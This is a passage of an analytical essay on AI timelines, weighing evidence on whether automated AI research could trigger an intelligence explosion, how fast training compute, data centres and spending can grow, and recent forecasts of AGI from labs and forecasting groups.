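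The comparison is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho's best guess, which the analysis lists but does not use here, is tenfold a year. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar impasse with a different argument. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each chip delivers on those tasks. Neither can replace the other, because a million copies of a weak model still can't do the tasks that only people can do, and a very capable model that is expensive to run yields few researchers. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and 49% of the simulated cases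 end in an explosion. No explosion occurs in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress end in one. Tadepalli's model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the 49% is too high if premise 4 is right about experiments.

There is direct evidence that AI researchers run out of easy improvements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The task has a clear score and fairly cheap experiments, so a lack of chips probably didn't stop the agents.

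Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could become very good at the kinds of research benchmarks measure, and so speed up measurable algorithmic progress, while remaining poor at finding major breakthroughs such as efficient learning in new environments. They add that a narrow system might still find such a breakthrough by accident while optimizing for a better score.

### Davidson on scale-dependent algorithms

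Estimates of past algorithmic progress may overstate what AI researchers could do with fixed compute, because part of the measured gain came from running old inventions at larger scale. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but argues that the effect is small if companies measure progress often.

In Davidson's first example, which uses invented numbers, mixture-of-experts networks give a 1.1-fold gain when someone discovers them and a fourfold gain once training runs are 1,000 times larger. If compute didn't grow, only the smaller gain would be available.

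But Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and compute grows much less in that time. The bias is modest even in a second invented example, where the models are a year apart. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company can train a model using the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

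On the logarithmic scale these models use, the correction removes about a quarter of the year's progress. That is fairly small, but it could matter near the threshold for an explosion. If research inputs tripled over the same year, the return to research in this example would fall from 1.10, just above the threshold, to 0.83, clearly below it. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, 1.07, is just as close to the threshold. It rests on published studies, some of which cover many years, so the right correction for it could be larger.

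Davidson's argument also addresses only one problem caused by scale dependence, that of measuring past progress, whereas premise 4 is about finding new ideas. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, raises the second problem, that automated researchers with small experiment budgets might not notice breakthroughs that help only at large scale.

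Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing and companies wanted them. If compute stopped growing, they suggest, AI researchers could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. This is plausible, but the missing pieces of AGI may not be among the methods that work at small scale.

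### Reports from the laboratories

According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. In an interview that *The News International* reported on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

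Both statements can be true. AI may have contributed a lot to work that would otherwise have slowed as easy improvements ran out, leaving the overall rate about the same. The laboratory also released more models between the report and the interview. But the October statement is better evidence for now, because it rests on a measured trend while the November one is an executive's description.

Other companies report large effects on their staff's work but say much less about their research progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4- to 2-fold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it evidently thinks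 AI labour is worth diverting chips from other research.

An eightfold increase in code may change the pace of research only modestly. If writing code takes a third of a project's time and AI does it eight times as fast, the project still takes 71% as long as before. If the rest of the time is spent waiting for training runs, only more chips or better-chosen experiments will shorten that wait.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. In April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. Better choices could replace compute, but the comparison doesn't measure how much compute they save.

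A company could measure that directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. Using AI agents as the labour would make the experiment cheaper. The company could also ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

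## If scale sets the pace, how long would AGI take?

If research has to wait for training runs, the date of AGI depends on how quickly companies can add compute. On that basis, mesaoptimizer expected in a 2024 comment that AGI, defined as AI that generalises as well as a person, would take at least a decade and perhaps two.

### The 14-year sum

mesaoptimizer guessed that the search for a suitable network would need at least three more orders of magnitude of "optimization power". Going by Epoch AI's historical trends, mesaoptimizer allowed two years for the first. Each later one would take twice as long as the one before:

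2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years

That would take until 2038. The figure of three orders of magnitude is an intuition, as mesaoptimizer admitted, and the comment doesn't name a model to count from. The calculation also treats optimization power as training compute, so better algorithms don't shorten the estimate. It ends at a network just general enough to start improving itself, which mesaoptimizer expected once AI could run machine-learning experiments alone. This is a narrower test than doing the full range of mental work. The agents that METR set to work on NanoGPT already run such experiments, though their progress soon levelled off.

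The doubling represents slow construction, but the overruns mesaoptimizer expected (twice the planned time for 80% of the planned capacity) would not produce it alone. If every order of magnitude took twice its planned two years, each would take four years and the total would be 12. For each order to take twice as long as the last, the planned times must also keep growing. The missing 20% of capacity matters little because it is a tenth of an order of magnitude, or about two months of growth at mesaoptimizer's starting rate.

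Measured growth was faster than two years per order. In 2024 Epoch AI put it at about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Our World in Data now gives 4.3-fold from the same database. At 4.1-fold, an order of magnitude takes 1/log₁₀(4.1), or about 1.6 years. The table shows how many years different assumptions give:

| Time per order of magnitude | One order | Three orders | Five orders |
|---|---|---|---|
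| 2 years, then doubling (mesaoptimizer) | 2 | 14 | 62 |
| 1.6 years, then doubling | 1.6 | 11 | 51 |
| 2 years, then one year longer each time | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| 1.6 years every time | 1.6 | 4.9 | 8.2 |

If each order of magnitude of scale takes twice as long as the one before, it takes longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the answer depends mostly on how many orders of magnitude we guess AGI needs.

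The third row simplifies a published estimate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which is the wait between planning a model and deploying it. A company that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent chips almost immediately. Building a data centre takes one to two years, and an investment of about $300 billion may require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years to build. The estimate applies to a company's total compute, so training runs can keep growing quickly for a while if they take a larger share of it.

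### Bigger budgets and cheaper chips

A reply in the thread said that training compute was growing fast because developers kept spending more, which they could do only while their models kept succeeding. If budgets stayed flat, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured fivefold growth in the training compute of frontier language models. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If spending stayed flat, compute would take 5.8 years to grow by one order of magnitude and 17 years to grow by three, which is longer than mesaoptimizer's estimate.

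Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, by the time compute had risen by three orders of magnitude, a run would cost about 216 times as much. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost roughly $400 million, so that run would cost about $86 billion, which a very rich company might just be able to afford. A run with five orders of magnitude more compute would cost about $3 trillion.

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. If training compute grows fivefold a year from 2024 to 2029 and 1.49-fold a year after that, growing by three orders of magnitude would take only 4.3 years, all within the fast period, but five would take almost 14. On this view,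 AGI comes either fairly soon or much later, depending on whether developers reach the compute it requires before limited funding slows growth.

### Has training compute slowed down?

The reply in the thread also predicted that data centres under construction in 2024 would allow training runs two orders of magnitude larger than the original GPT-4's, and that the full effect would show only by late 2026. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run, took about 47 times as much. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates the largest pretraining runs of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 65 times GPT-4, and identifies Claude Mythos 5 as probably one of them. The prediction of 100 times was a little high but close.

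Training compute has also grown faster than mesaoptimizer's schedule, in which the first order of magnitude takes until 2026 and the second until 2030. If we count from GPT-4, Grok 4 passed the first in July 2025, and the largest runs are now most of the way to the second. Counting from GPT-4 gives developers a head start, because it was already over a year old when mesaoptimizer wrote. But *Model size scaling* projects runs of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, which is three orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 and ten years ahead of the schedule.

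Recent growth in compute looks slower. The compute record less than doubled between Grok 4 in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have multiplied it by 6.5. The slowdown may not be real, because Our World in Data has no compute figure for about half of notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic stated that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That is only about five times GPT-4's training compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the Mythos and Fable models could have used more. He thinks the models within that limit probably include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

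If that is right, orders of magnitude of training compute are a poor way to predict progress. Opus 4.6 completed almost six times as many steps of AISI's simulated network attack as GPT-4o, apparently after training compute had grown by less than one of mesaoptimizer's three orders of magnitude. Counting better algorithms as optimization power would also make the estimated time much shorter. Even if software progress were only twofold a year, the low end of Ho's range, fivefold growth in compute would bring the total to tenfold a year, so three orders of magnitude would take three years. At Ho's central estimate, they would take less than two.

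### Chips, buildings, power and money

Total compute shows less sign of a recent slowdown. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. If the compute used in training runs could grow only 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take 7.5 years.

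Compute spending at the leading companies is growing faster than that. You estimates that it is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's article on lead times had projected growth of 2.2-fold a year for OpenAI even before allowing for delays, so the projected slowdown has not yet appeared in spending.

Construction has so far gone better than mesaoptimizer feared. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100 chips. A nine-month training run using the whole site at 40% of peak speed would total about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 700 times the compute used to train GPT-4, or nearly three orders of magnitude more. However, an owner may not be able or willing to use a whole site for one run.

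The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects nothing much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth should then return to its trend, as two sites with more than twice Colossus 2's capacity open around the end of that year. One is Meta's Hyperion, which the lead-time article projected for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In general, Epoch AI thinks delays are more likely than early openings.

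Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Unless they then used more chips to compensate, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and three orders of magnitude would take 5.4 years.

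Electricity limits both the size and the number of sites. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares AI's total demand with that of New York state. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 in 2027. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

Money may be the tighter limit. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter of 2026, five of the largest technology companies would invest more than the cash their operations generate. The companies can borrow to cover the difference, but not indefinitely.

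Leading developers can still increase their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers two companies that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can't outpace the industry for long, and fourfold growth would require total investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks such investment would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

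A slowdown around 2029 is therefore plausible, but it would probably come too late to support the 14-year sum. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that, if chip supply were the only limit, a training run could reach 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Even the low end is 5,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Forecasts from late 2026

The most prominent recent forecasts are much shorter than 14 years, though they don't all forecast the same thing. In the AI Futures Project's November 10 update to its forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than use the best human researchers in the world without AI. The group, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*,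 gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first milestone is close to mesaoptimizer's self-improving network, while the second is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

This forecast depends mainly on AI doing research. Its most important evidence is a METR study of Anthropic, described in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured by a combined score (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80%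 of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

They then extended the trend in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff's own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027. But that model is weak support for a precise date, because even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, and the group hasn't settled on an explanation.

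The group's earlier forecasts relied more on compute. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute to cause further delay, before counting any help from AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated how much effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, developers would need to automate coding, which is a more careful version of mesaoptimizer's question about orders of magnitude.

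Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecasts a lower threshold he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. According to Digg, on November 25 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. In an earlier interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expected full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033.

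Legg has predicted AGI by about 2028 for well over a decade. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he originally based the date on expecting computing power and data to keep growing exponentially. The move to 65% probably has more to do with what recent models can do.

Demis Hassabis also sets a high bar but expects AI to reach it sooner. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects AGI, meaning human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. He thinks one or two breakthroughs may still be missing, so his forecast depends on ideas as well as compute.

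Leaders of AI companies have an interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon, but their recent record is fairly good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts, skilled forecasters and the general public expected too little progress. Todd found that events the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast by the same factor would put AGI between 2028 and 2035, but a pattern found in six-month predictions may not hold over several years.
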